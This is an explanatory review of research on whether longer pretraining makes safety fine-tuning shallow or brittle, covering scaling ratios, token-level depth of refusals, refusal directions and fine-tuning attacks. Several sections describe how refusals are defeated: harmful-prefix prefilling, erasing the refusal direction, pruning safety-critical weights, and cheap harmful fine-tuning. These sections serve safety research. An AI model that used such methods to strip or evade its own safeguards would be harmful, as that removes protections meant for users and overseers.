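# Does longer pretraining make safety fine-tuning shallower or more brittle?

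## What do longer pretraining, shallow safety training and brittle safety training mean?

A large language model is a neural network that produces text one piece at a time. Developers train it in two stages. In pretraining, it learns to predict the text in a very large collection of web pages, code, papers and other documents. In post-training, developers train it on much smaller sets of examples so that it follows instructions and behaves acceptably in conversation. Safety fine-tuning is the part of post-training meant to make a model refuse harmful requests and act on intended values.

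*Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2022) surveyed the largest models of the time, most of which had been trained on about 300 billion tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). Several open models from 2025 and 2026 were trained on more than 30 trillion. Safety fine-tuning still comes mostly at the end and has to modify the network that pretraining produced. Researchers have therefore begun to ask whether longer pretraining makes the safety changes more superficial, or makes them wear off sooner. These are separate concerns, and "longer" also has two meanings.

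### From raw text to a model that refuses

During pretraining, the network reads a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next token. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, averaged over the text. A probability of one quarter gives a loss of about 1.39, and a probability of one half gives 0.69. Many papers instead report perplexity, the exponential of the average loss, which would be 4 and 2 for these losses. Lower values of either measure mean better predictions.

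After each batch of text, the training algorithm nudges the network's weights, also called parameters, in the direction that lowers the loss. In its simplest form the update is

$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta_t\, g_t,$$

where $\theta_t$ stands for all the weights at step $t$, $g_t$ is the gradient (the direction in which the loss rises fastest) and $\eta_t$ is the learning rate, the size of the step. Developers usually lower the learning rate as pretraining goes on. Hoffmann and colleagues cut it by a factor of ten over each run.

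A checkpoint is a copy of the model's weights saved partway through training. A single pretraining run yields a series of checkpoints, each trained for longer than the last, which researchers can fine-tune and compare. However, a checkpoint from the middle of a long run is saved while the learning rate is still high, whereas a model meant to train for only that long would have finished at a low one. Hoffmann and colleagues found that the mid-run loss is higher than the loss a properly finished short run would reach, and they trace part of an earlier error in the field to this difference.

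Pretraining produces a base model, which does little more than continue text. Given a question about making a weapon, it might answer or write five more questions in the same style. Post-training changes this, commonly in three steps. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model trains on example conversations with the same kind of next-token loss as in pretraining. For safety, these conversations include harmful requests paired with refusals. Preference training uses pairs of answers to the same prompt, with one marked as better. *OLMo-Detect* (2026) describes direct preference optimization (DPO) as training the model directly on such pairs, whereas the older method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, first trains a separate model to score answers. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers and the training algorithm reinforces those that score well. For some tasks,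 a fixed rule can score the answers, for instance by checking whether a mathematical answer is correct.

Few developers disclose how much of this material concerns safety, but the Allen Institute for AI does. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) lists the prompts used in each step for the institute's Olmo 3 Think models. For the 7-billion-parameter version, safety accounts for about 90,000 of 2.27 million SFT prompts (4%) and 11,881 of 200,000 preference prompts (about 6%). The roughly 105,000 reinforcement-learning prompts cover mathematics, coding, instruction following and general chat, and have no safety category. Safety made up a larger share of SFT in the previous generation, OLMo 2, at about 111,000 of 939,000 prompts (12%), based on figures in *OLMo-Detect*.

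Safety behaviour can still change during a training stage that does not target it. The 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 Think scored 64.8 on the institute's safety tests after SFT, 65.3 after preference training and 68.8 after reinforcement learning. When the team extended reinforcement learning from 750 steps to 2,300, the score rose to 83.6.

Post-training uses far fewer tokens than the stages before it. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) counts 5.93 trillion pretraining tokens for Olmo 3 7B, plus 150 billion in later specialised stages, against 45 billion for post-training, a ratio of about 135 to 1. For SmolLM3, a 3-billion-parameter open model, it counts 11.2 trillion against 37.5 billion, or about 300 to 1. If safety examples were of average length, they would make up a few hundredths of one percent of all the tokens Olmo 3 7B was trained on.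 The true share is probably lower, because long worked solutions in mathematics and code take up so many of the post-training tokens.

The border between pretraining and post-training is blurry. Ettinger and colleagues put instruction data and reasoning traces into "midtraining", a stretch of 100 billion tokens near the end of pretraining, to prepare the model for post-training. Post-training recipes also differ. DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes training separate specialist models for areas such as mathematics and coding, each with supervised fine-tuning and then reinforcement learning, before training a single model to imitate them all. Most experiments on pretraining length use a much simpler recipe than either of these, often a single round of supervised fine-tuning.

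### How long is long?

A token count means little without the size of the model. The usual yardstick comes from Hoffmann and colleagues, who trained over 400 models with between 70 million and 16 billion parameters. They asked how to divide a fixed amount of computation between a bigger network and more text. One of their three methods fits the final loss with

$$L(N, D) = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}},$$

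where $N$ is the number of parameters, $D$ the number of training tokens and $E$ the part of the loss that no model can remove, because text is partly unpredictable. The second term shrinks as the network grows, the third as it reads more. Training costs about $6ND$ arithmetic operations, so a developer with a fixed budget can shrink one term only by letting the other grow. All three methods put the best balance at raising $N$ and $D$ in roughly equal proportion, which keeps the ratio $D/N$ nearly constant. In their estimates a 1-billion-parameter model should get 20.2 billion tokens and a 10-billion-parameter model 205 billion. Hence the rule of thumb of 20 tokens per parameter. Chinchilla, the model they built to test the idea, had 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, exactly 20.

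Developers soon left that ratio behind. Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, cite two of Meta's models. For Llama-2-7B,

$$\frac{1.8 \times 10^{12}\ \text{tokens}}{7 \times 10^{9}\ \text{parameters}} \approx 257,$$

which is 13 times the compute-optimal ratio. For Llama-3-8B, 15 trillion tokens over 8 billion parameters gives 1,875, or about 94 times. It is easy to mix up the ratio and the multiple. Roberts, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal*, list Llama-2-7B at about 290 times the recommended ratio, but 290 is its number of tokens per parameter (they count 2 trillion tokens), and the multiple is about 14.

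Later models are pretrained for even longer. *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) describes training every model in Alibaba's Qwen3 family, whatever its size, on over 30 trillion tokens and then on about 5 trillion more of higher quality. Liquid AI's *LFM2.5-350M* (March 2026) is an extreme case because the model is small enough to run on a Raspberry Pi, yet the company raised its pretraining from 10 trillion tokens to 28 trillion.

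| Model | Parameters | Pretraining tokens | Tokens per parameter | Token count from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla | 70B | 1.4T | 20 | Hoffmann and colleagues |
| Llama-2-7B | 7B | 1.8T | 257 | Springer and colleagues |
| Llama-3-8B | 8B | 15T | 1,875 | Springer and colleagues |
| Apertus 70B | 70B | 15T | 214 | Ettinger and colleagues |
| Olmo 3 32B (main stage only) | 32B | 5.5T | 172 | Ettinger and colleagues |
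| Olmo 3 7B (main stage only) | 7B | 5.9T | about 850 | Ettinger and colleagues |
| Qwen3 32B | 32B | over 35T | about 1,100 | *Qwen3 Technical Report* |
| Qwen3 0.6B | 0.6B | over 35T | about 58,000 | *Qwen3 Technical Report* |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 1.6T (49B active) | 33T | 21 (673) | *DeepSeek-V4* |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 284B (13B active) | 32T | 113 (2,462) | *DeepSeek-V4* |
| LFM2.5-350M | 0.35B | 28T | 80,000 | Liquid AI |

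The two DeepSeek models are mixture-of-experts networks, which use only a fraction of their weights for any one token. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's training data matches the 20-token rule almost exactly if we count all its weights, but is more than thirty times the rule's amount if we count only the active ones. Hoffmann and colleagues derived the rule from dense networks, so neither count is clearly right.

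"Longer" pretraining can mean more tokens in total, $D$, or more tokens per parameter, $D/N$. In the table, the two Olmo 3 models were pretrained on nearly the same amount of text, but the smaller one has about five times as many tokens per parameter. Overtraining here means pretraining on more tokens than the compute-optimal number for the model's size, so it depends on $D/N$. An experiment that follows one model through its checkpoints can't separate the effects of $D$ and $D/N$, because both increase together.

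"Overtraining" can also mean fine-tuning a model for so long that it memorises its examples or drifts away from useful behaviour. This can happen with any pretraining budget. Ettinger and colleagues guard against it by limiting SFT to two passes over the data and stopping preference training early. Springer and colleagues use "catastrophic overtraining" for a pretraining problem, in which extra pretraining improves the base model but leaves it worse after fine-tuning.

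Developers overtrain models on purpose, to reduce the computation needed to run them. Compute-optimal training minimises the computation needed to build a model and ignores the computation needed to run it, which is about $2N$ operations per token. By the $6ND$ formula, Llama-3-8B took about a fifth more computation to train than Chinchilla did, but it needs almost nine times less to generate each token. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) gives this reason and describes trading more training compute for less inference compute. *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal* (Sardana, Doubov and Frankle, 2024) works out the trade-off formally and finds that a developer who expects heavy use should train on up to thousands of tokens per parameter.

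Repeated sampling strengthens the case for overtraining small models. If a system may try a problem many times and needs only one correct answer, a smaller model gets more attempts on the same budget. Roberts and colleagues fixed both the training and answering budgets and compared models on eight tasks. On LAMBADA, which tests predicting the last word of a passage, their best overtrained model had 37 million parameters, could make about 27 attempts, and succeeded 49.9% of the time. Their best compute-optimal model had 455 million parameters, could make about two attempts, and succeeded 27.3% of the time. All their models had fewer than a billion parameters, so the exact optimum for a commercial system is uncertain, but the incentive to overtrain is clear. Small, heavily overtrained models are also the ones that people download and fine-tune on modest hardware, so the durability of their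 safety training matters a great deal.

### Plasticity, sensitivity, depth and durability

Discussions of whether longer pretraining "hurts" safety training tend to combine four separate questions. Here, $\theta_0$ denotes the base model's weights, $\theta_1$ its weights after safety fine-tuning, and $\theta_2$ its weights after somebody fine-tunes it again for another purpose.

Plasticity is how well a model learns a new behaviour, moving from $\theta_0$ to $\theta_1$, given a fixed number of examples and training steps. In *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity*, Han, Bordt and colleagues (2026) measure it by fine-tuning a base model on a task and scoring it on that task. They point out that two models with similar pretraining loss can differ in plasticity. One of their twelve tasks is a safety task, which they score with an automatic judge of harmfulness. Their overtrained models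 were trained on 140 tokens per parameter, far fewer than Llama-3-8B.

Learning refusals may also make the model worse at things it could already do. Sensitivity is how much existing performance the model loses for a weight change of a given size. It is $L(\theta_0 + \Delta) - L(\theta_0)$, where $\Delta$ is a change of fixed length and $L$ is the loss on ordinary text. Springer and colleagues measure it by adding random noise to the weights and recording how much perplexity rises. They also fine-tune with a fixed learning rate to keep the size of the change roughly constant. A model can be both plastic and sensitive if it learns refusals quickly and gets worse at arithmetic in the process.

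Depth describes the difference between $\theta_0$ and $\theta_1$, and people who call safety training shallow are making a claim about that difference. Safety fine-tuning might alter only the first few words of a reply or the whole reply. It might change a few weights or many, and it might teach the model to refuse without changing anything we would call its values.

Brittleness is how easily later fine-tuning, the step from $\theta_1$ to $\theta_2$, undoes safety training. The usual measure is the attack success rate, the share of harmful requests or attacks that get a harmful answer, before and after that fine-tuning. There is evidence linking shallowness to brittleness, but the definitions don't guarantee that a shallow change is brittle, because a small change could sit in weights that later training rarely changes.

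An invented example shows how widely these properties can differ. Two models of equal size start out answering 90 of 100 harmful test requests. Model A had a short pretraining and model B a long one. A developer trains each on refusals until it answers only 5 of the 100, which takes 2,000 examples for A and 300 for B. Neither loses more than a point on a general knowledge test. A customer then fine-tunes both on the same thousand harmless conversations about billing. Now A answers 12 of the harmful requests, and B answers 70. Model B learned refusals more easily but also lost them more easily, so it had higher plasticity and lower durability. Tests on the day of release would have found the two models equally safe. These results don't show how deep the safety training was in B, because it may have changed only the model's opening words, or it may have changed the model thoroughly before the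 customer's fine-tuning reversed it.

Real models might just as well show the reverse. If long pretraining makes a network rigid, safety behaviour should be harder to teach and also harder to remove. If long pretraining instead makes a network sensitive, each step of later fine-tuning should damage more of what the model does. This may include refusals, but most studies of sensitivity measure general ability and never test refusals. Developers can protect ability by keeping the weight change small, but Springer and colleagues note that this also limits what the model can learn. A developer who fine-tunes a sensitive model gently to preserve its abilities could therefore end up with weaker safety training, even if the network could have learned more.

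## How deeply does safety fine-tuning change a model?

Safety fine-tuning could be shallow for reasons unrelated to the length of pretraining. Researchers have looked for its effects in a model's outputs, weights and internal activations, and found mostly small changes. They disagree about what a small change means, because some also find safety-related information well into unsafe replies.

### The superficial alignment hypothesis

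*LIMA* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2023) gave the name "superficial alignment hypothesis" to the idea that a model gains nearly all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and that alignment only teaches it which format to use when interacting with users. To test this, Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned a 65-billion-parameter model on just 1,000 prompts and answers, about 750,000 tokens, with no reinforcement learning. Human judges found its answers at least as good as GPT-4's on 43% of 300 test prompts, and at least as good as Google Bard's on 58%.

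The evidence on safety was more limited. Only 13 of the training prompts were toxic or malicious, each paired with a full or partial refusal. These few examples taught the model to refuse, but not reliably. It responded safely to 80% of 30 sensitive test prompts, but to only six of the ten with malicious intent, and it did worse when the intent was implicit.

Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023), in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, compared tuned models with their base models token by token. They generated replies with the tuned model, then checked how highly the base model ranked each token given the same preceding text. Over 1,000 examples, Llama-2-7B and its chat version had the same top-ranked token at 77.7% of positions, and the chat model's token was among the base model's top three at 92.2%. The tokens on which the models differed were mostly stylistic ("Thank", "However") or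 came from refusals and disclaimers ("sorry", "cannot"). The gap between the models shrank as the reply went on.

These percentages can mislead, because the base model was always continuing text that the tuned model had written. In a 300-token reply, 8% of positions is 24 tokens. If two of those tokens are "I cannot", they determine most of what the rest of the reply says.

Critics of the hypothesis pointed out that performance on many tasks keeps rising with much more fine-tuning than 1,000 examples. Part of the dispute was about words, since nobody had defined "knowledge" or "superficial". *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* restates the hypothesis as a claim about information. Given a model with weights $\theta$, the complexity of a task $T$ is the length of the shortest program $P$ that uses the model to reach a score $\delta$:

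$$C(T_\delta \mid \theta) = \min_P \{\mathrm{len}(P) : \mathrm{score}_T(P_\theta) \geq \delta\}.$$

The program may contain a prompt, compressed training examples or extra weights. Under this definition, the hypothesis is that many tasks that would otherwise need a long program need only a short one after pretraining. A program of 4,358 bits, about 545 bytes, brought the pretrained Olmo 3 32B to 72.2% on grade-school mathematics. The pretrained SmolLM3 needed about 6 gigabytes to reach its best score. After post-training, programs longer than about 10,000 bits made little difference for either SmolLM3 or Olmo 3 7B. Post-training mostly made existing abilities easier to reach, although its data had included training material for the same benchmarks. No task in the study concerned safety, so the number of bits needed to make a base model refuse is unknown.

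*Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) separates what a model represents from how it turns this into an answer. Laubrock trained simple classifiers, called probes, on the internal activations of six open-weight base models and their post-trained versions. The probes did well at telling human-written from AI-written German texts, but the models' own answers were poor, and post-training made them worse on average. For negated statements, the probes distinguished true from false almost perfectly in every model, and post-training corrected the wrong answers that several base models gave.

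Laubrock then combined layers from different checkpoints to locate these changes. The weights responsible were in the early layers for the authorship task and in the middle layers for negation. Post-training therefore left most of the representation of the text alone and changed how the model uses it to answer. "Superficial" describes what the model learned better than it describes the location of the change, which was well inside the network. Neither task involves refusal, but the same gap between representation and answer appears in work on safety.

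### How many tokens deep?

Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, measured depth along the reply. They took 330 harmful instructions from a benchmark called HEx-PHI and paired each with a harmful answer. At every position $k$ they compared the next-token probabilities of the aligned and base models:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_{\text{aligned}}(\cdot \mid x, y_{<k}) \,\|\, \pi_{\text{base}}(\cdot \mid x, y_{<k})\big),$$

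where $x$ is the instruction and $y_{<k}$ is the harmful answer up to that point. This quantity, the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, is zero when the two models agree exactly and grows as they part. Suppose, for illustration, that only two next tokens are possible. If the aligned model gives one of them a probability of 0.98 and the base model gives it 0.30, the divergence is about 1.09. With probabilities of 0.60 and 0.55, it is about 0.005.

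For both Llama-2-7B and Gemma-7B, the chat model diverged from its base model far more over the first few tokens than later on. Some of this divergence may come from training that had nothing to do with safety, since the comparison covers every difference between the two models. Qi and colleagues also studied refusals directly. Llama-2-7B-Chat opened with "I cannot" or "I apologize" on 96.1% of the harmful instructions, so they made the base models, which had no safety training, begin their replies the same way. With the opening "I apologize, but I cannot", the share of harmful replies fell from 68.6% to 2.1% for base Llama-2-7B and from 85.4% to 1.0% for base Gemma-7B. These models had already learned in pretraining how a refusal continues, so safety training needed to supply little more than the opening.

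Llama-2-7B-Chat gave no harmful answers to the instructions alone, but when the first five tokens of its reply were taken from a harmful answer, it continued harmfully in 42.1% of cases. With forty such tokens, the rate rose to 57.0%.

Qi and colleagues explain this by what the training rewards. The probability of a harmful answer $h$ is a product,

$$\pi(h \mid x) = \pi(h_1 \mid x) \times \pi(h_{>1} \mid x, h_1),$$

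and training can push it to zero through the first factor alone, leaving the second at 1. Nothing in the usual data discourages this. People who write example refusals don't begin them with half a harmful answer. In reinforcement learning the model trains on its own replies, and once it always opens with a refusal, it almost never produces the harmful openings that would earn a penalty.

### Training past the opening words

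If missing examples cause the problem, adding them should help. Qi and colleagues built "recovery examples", in which a harmful request is followed by up to 100 tokens of a harmful answer that then switches abruptly to a refusal. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat further on 256 harmful requests in this format, mixed with ordinary instructions to keep the model useful.

| Attack on Llama-2-7B-Chat | Success before | Success after |
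|---|---|---|
| Harmful opening, 5 tokens | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| Harmful opening, 40 tokens | 57.0% | 4.5% |
| Optimised text added to the request (HEx-PHI) | 36.5% | 18.4% |
| Optimised text added to the request (AdvBench) | 65.6% | 19.0% |
| Varied sampling settings (HEx-PHI) | 54.9% | 11.3% |
| Varied sampling settings (MaliciousInstruct) | 84.3% | 1.0% |

The divergence from the base model also rose at later positions, as intended. The model's win rate on a test of general helpfulness fell only slightly, from 51.8% to 49.5%.

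Later work found limits to this remedy. In *Any-Depth Alignment*, Zhang, Estornell and colleagues (2025) tested a Gemma-2-9B model that had received this training. They gave it harmful openings of 500 tokens, five times the longest in Qi and colleagues' recovery examples. The model refused to continue in 47% to 61% of cases, depending on the test set. The ordinary chat model almost never refused, so the training helped a lot, but it left the model far from safe.

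Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, put harmful text in the middle of a refusal instead of at the start. After recovery training, attacks using 25 to 100 harmful tokens succeeded on 18% to 34% of requests, compared with 4% to 21% when the same amount of text came at the start. When they trained the model to recover from the worst of many randomly chosen positions, the success rate of mid-reply attacks fell to between 3% and 6%. A control model that had only received more plain refusals failed on at least 75% of requests under both attacks, so adding more of the usual safety data did not make the training deeper.

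Qi and colleagues' other remedy protects the opening tokens during later fine-tuning. It multiplies the usual gradient at position $t$ by a weight

$$w_t = 2\sigma\!\left(\beta_t \log \frac{\pi_{\text{aligned}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}\right),$$

where $\sigma$ is the sigmoid function, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and $\pi_\theta$ is the model under training. The weight starts at 1 and shrinks as the model makes the training token more likely than it was in the aligned model. If a token has become ten times as likely, the weight is about 0.02 with $\beta_t = 2$ and 0.89 with $\beta_t = 0.1$. Qi and colleagues used 0.5 for the first token, 2 for the next four and 0.1 for the rest, so fine-tuning could change the body of a reply but hardly its opening.

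After fine-tuning on 100 harmful examples, Llama-2-7B-Chat answered 88.9% of harmful requests with the ordinary loss and 4.6% with the protective loss. After fine-tuning on harmless dialogue summaries, it answered 23.4% and 3.2%, and the protective loss made its summaries only slightly worse. The protective loss lowered accuracy more in mathematics, from 41.7% to 37.4%, though Gemma showed no such drop. This method protects the shallow safety training without making it deeper. It also works only if the person doing the fine-tuning uses it. A company selling fine-tuning as a service can ensure that, but a publisher of downloadable weights can't.

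### Refusal in activations and weights

A reply's opening words are only the visible result of computation in many layers. As a model processes text, it holds a long list of numbers, its activations, for each token at each layer. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, averaged these activations over 128 harmful instructions, did the same for 128 harmless ones, and subtracted:

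$$r = \mu_{\text{harmful}} - \mu_{\text{harmless}}.$$

They computed such a vector for each layer and for several token positions just after the instruction, and kept the one that controlled refusal best. Erasing that vector's direction from the activations largely stopped the models refusing harmful requests. Adding the vector made them refuse harmless ones. Gemma 7B, for example, declined to list the health benefits of yoga, saying that yoga could be dangerous. Both interventions worked in all 13 open chat models they tried, which ranged from 1.8 to 72 billion parameters.

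In some models, the effect depended on the system prompt. With the direction removed from its weights, Llama-2 7B produced harmful answers to 79.9% of test requests without its standard system prompt, but to only 22.6% with it. The system prompt made little difference for Qwen 7B.

Later studies have found more than one direction that can control refusal. Wollschläger and colleagues, whose work is summarised in *Minionese* (2026), found whole families of them. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compares 11 kinds of refusal and finds a distinct direction for each. The directions for safety refusals are closer to one another than to those for refusals over missing information or ability. The 11 directions share a common core, and steering along any of them produces much the same trade-off between refusing harmful requests and refusing too much.

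We also can't infer much from a single direction about how much safety training changed the model, because many changes spread across the network could all feed into that direction. The experiments do show that disrupting that one direction is enough to make refusal fail.

Wei, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications*, searched the weights of Llama-2-7B-Chat and Llama-2-13B-Chat for such a point. One of their methods scores each weight by

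$$I(W_{ij}) = \left| W_{ij} \cdot \nabla_{W_{ij}} L \right|,$$

which approximates how much the loss would change if that weight were zero. They computed one score on refusals and another on ordinary instructions, then picked out weights that mattered for refusing and not for general ability. These made up about 3% of the total. Setting them to zero raised the attack success rate from 0 to over 90%, while average accuracy on six general tests fell only mildly. A related method, which removes whole patterns from each weight matrix instead of single weights, needed about 2.5% of the patterns.

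The 3% of weights that Wei and colleagues identified are the safety weights that someone can remove with little loss of general ability. The figure doesn't measure how much of the model safety training changes, because they did not compare the weights before and after it. Their method also leaves out, by design, any weight that serves both safety and general ability, and recognising a fraudulent request surely takes some general ability. Freezing the 3% gave little protection against later fine-tuning, which seems to work by changing other weights.

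Training can make refusal less dependent on one direction. In *Beyond Surface Alignment*, Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2025) erased the refusal direction at random layers and token positions during safety fine-tuning, so that the model had to learn to refuse without it. This cut attack success rates by about 95% across four model families and six kinds of attack. They did not test fine-tuning attacks, so the result doesn't show whether this deeper refusal would survive further fine-tuning.

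### A safety signal deep in the reply

Safety fine-tuning looks shallow even in recent models, judging by their outputs. Zhang and colleagues found that beginning a response with 25 tokens of harmful text cut refusal rates from nearly 100% to below 10% in several chat models, including OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 was more resistant, but it refused less than 25% of the time after 100 tokens.

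Zhang and colleagues got a different result when they looked inside the models. Every chat model has a marker that opens the assistant's turn. They inserted this marker again in the middle of a reply and trained a linear classifier on the activations there. The classifier distinguished harmful replies from harmless ones with over 99.5% accuracy, and when used to stop generation, it caught nearly all harmful replies at depths of up to 2,500 tokens. Classifiers trained on the activations at the reply's last ordinary token did consistently worse. For some models, inserting the marker was enough to restore refusals without a classifier. Claude Sonnet 4 again refused over 95% of the time when the marker was inserted after 500 harmful tokens.

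This counts against the strongest version of the shallowness claim, in which nothing related to safety remains once a response has opened without a refusal. But the classifier's accuracy doesn't show that safety training created the signal. Zhang and colleagues studied chat models, and a base model may well separate harmful from harmless text too, having been trained on plenty of both. The success of the bare marker is stronger evidence of safety training's effect, because refusal training always places the refusal right after that marker, and the models seem to have learned to associate refusing with that position. They can refuse at any point in a response, but ordinary generation never triggers a refusal partway through.

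*Minionese* describes a similar split in work by Zhao and colleagues, who found separate directions for harmfulness and refusal. Some attacks suppress the refusal while the model still represents the request as harmful.

Models that write out their reasoning before answering can lose the refusal signal even earlier. *First Token Matters* (Yang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) compared three such models, distilled from DeepSeek-R1, with ordinary chat models from the same families. While the models read a harmful request, the signal was partly similar in both groups. It dropped sharply at the first generated token in the reasoning models, which nearly always began with a word like "Okay". Forcing a single safety-related word at that position cut the attack success rate from 49.2% to 20.1% in the 7-billion-parameter model and from 37.4% to 4.5% in the 8-billion-parameter model. Such a small change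 could only work if the model already had much of what it needs to refuse.

### Equal refusals, unequal odds

Most of these experiments force a model off its usual path. Kapoor, Fortes and colleagues (2026), in *Refusal Is Not Robustness*, ask instead how likely it is to leave that path by chance. Their "harmful reachability" is the total probability of all harmful continuations up to a length $L$:

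$$H_L(x) = \sum_{y_{1:L}\ \text{harmful}} p(y_{1:L} \mid x).$$

There are too many possible continuations to add up, so the method follows only the most likely tokens at each step and uses a judge model to label the results. The discarded branches may contain additional harmful text, so the estimate is a lower bound.

Kapoor and colleagues tested four open chat models on 100 harmful requests. When each model always chose its likeliest next token, none gave a harmful answer, so a standard test would have scored them all as perfectly safe. But their harmful reachability differed by about two orders of magnitude, with 0.004 for two Qwen2.5 models and 0.211 for Mistral-7B. The order reversed when the researchers rephrased the requests with 18 known attack templates and took the worst case, which gave about 0.91 for the Qwen models and 0.78 for Mistral. A low value on plain requests was therefore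 not evidence that safety fine-tuning had changed a model deeply. A study of pretraining length that counts only refusals could miss large differences in safety between checkpoints with identical refusal rates.

### Could longer pretraining be the cause?

These studies show that safety training is often shallow, but not whether longer pretraining makes it shallower, because none of them varied the pretraining budget while holding the rest of the training fixed. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* comes closest, since it compares random, pretrained and post-trained weights, but it includes no models from partway through pretraining. Refusal depended on a single direction in both Llama-2 7B and Llama-3 8B, two of the 13 models Arditi and colleagues studied, even though Llama-3 8B had about seven times as many pretraining tokens per parameter. Meta also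 changed the data and the post-training between the two, so this similarity is weak evidence that the pretraining budget doesn't matter.

The proposed explanations for shallowness make different predictions about the pretraining budget. Lyu and colleagues base theirs on the base model's confidence. In ordinary fine-tuning, the push on the correct token's score is proportional to $1 - p$, where $p$ is the probability the model already gives that token, so the push is 0.98 when $p$ is 0.02 but only 0.05 when $p$ is 0.95. Once a refusal has begun, the base model can predict much of the rest, so training on the later tokens changes it little. Lyu and colleagues prove that if the base model gives every token after some position a probability above $1-\epsilon$, the gradient from those positions is at most of order $\sqrt{\epsilon}$, and that with small enough steps, the model's predictions for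 those tokens stay close to the base model's throughout training.

Real models only loosely meet that condition. In Llama-2-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, the probabilities rose steeply after the opening, but Lyu and colleagues argue that values around 0.5 are high for open-ended text, and fine-tuning still pushes on a token at 0.5 with half its full strength. Pretraining budget could still matter under this argument. Longer pretraining generally improves next-token prediction, and if it also makes a model surer of how refusals continue, safety fine-tuning should concentrate even more on the opening. Lyu and colleagues do not test this, and their two Llama models differ in too many ways for a comparison between them to isolate the effect of pretraining length.

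*Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025) instead attributes shallow safety fine-tuning to the structure of next-token training. Early tokens influence every later prediction, so they receive gradient from many terms of the loss, while the signal from late tokens gets diluted in long contexts. That would hold at any pretraining budget, so it gives no reason to expect heavily overtrained models to be worse.

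Structure can't be the whole explanation, because models that predict one token at a time still change to different depths depending on their safety training. *ShallowDefend* (2026) trains a model to assess a request before deciding whether to answer. The change from training then spreads over the assessment and peaks near the decision, instead of concentrating on the first tokens. *SAVeR²* (2026) trains reasoning models on safety with automatically checkable rewards and reports high divergence from the base model throughout the reasoning and the answer, with little change on general questions. Since the form of the safety training has such a large effect, a fair test of pretraining length would have to give every checkpoint the same safety data, then measure divergence and recovery at many positions as well as whether the model refuses.

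## Why does later fine-tuning weaken safety behaviour?

People who fine-tune a released model usually want something ordinary from it, such as better answers about their products. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, showed that fine-tuning can weaken a model's refusals even when the training data contain nothing harmful. They tested Llama-2-7B-Chat and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo on 330 harmful instructions, and GPT-4 rated the harmfulness of each answer from 1 to 5. Fine-tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten openly harmful examples, which cost less than $0.20 through OpenAI's service, made it answer nearly any harmful request. Fine-tuning on Alpaca or Dolly, two harmless collections of general instructions, also made both models more harmful, but to a lesser degree. Qi and colleagues suggested that the models were forgetting their safety training,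 or that training for helpfulness works against refusing.

The effect persists in newer models. Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Routing Breaks*, gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct extra safety training, on either 256 or about 10,000 examples, until the models answered none of the harmful test requests. Training all the weights on 100 Alpaca examples then raised the attack success rate from 0% to between 59.6% and 85.7% in only about 25 updates. The larger safety dataset helped, but not much. Llama's rate rose to 59.6% with it and to 85.7% with the smaller one.

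However, this fine-tuning was harsh enough that the Llama model with more safety training also fell from 63.1% to 47.2% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. Gentler fine-tuning does less damage, and *Safety Offset Learning* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) found that ordinary harmless data weakened safety only modestly. But the direction of the effect is consistent. *Unforgotten Safety* (2025) reports higher attack success in Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B after training on mathematics, film-review sentiment or code, and *RefusalGuard* (2026) reports the same for Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B after mathematics.

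Researchers agree less about the cause. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) sorts the proposed explanations into those based on the model, the data and the movement of the weights. Three of the explanations are specific enough to compare.

### Gradient conflict

The simplest account is that some harmless examples push the weights in a direction that happens to undo refusals. Let $L_s$ be the loss on refusing harmful requests, $g_s$ its gradient, and $g_i$ the gradient of one fine-tuning example. A small training step on that example changes the safety loss to roughly

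$$L_s(\theta - \eta g_i) \approx L_s(\theta) - \eta\, g_s \cdot g_i.$$

The step makes the model safer when the two gradients point in similar directions, but it raises the safety loss when they point in opposing directions (a negative dot product), whatever the example is about. If this account is right, a developer could keep a model safe by removing the examples whose gradients oppose the safety gradient.

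Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, tested the related idea that the examples with the largest gradients do the most harm. They fine-tuned two models on 3,000 of Dolly's 15,000 examples, chosen in three ways.

| Examples used | Attack success, Qwen2.5-7B | Attack success, Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| None (before fine-tuning) | 2.1% | 3.2% |
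| Middling gradients | 5.8% | 4.9% |
| Random | 12.7% | 9.8% |
| Largest gradients | 18.4% | 15.1% |

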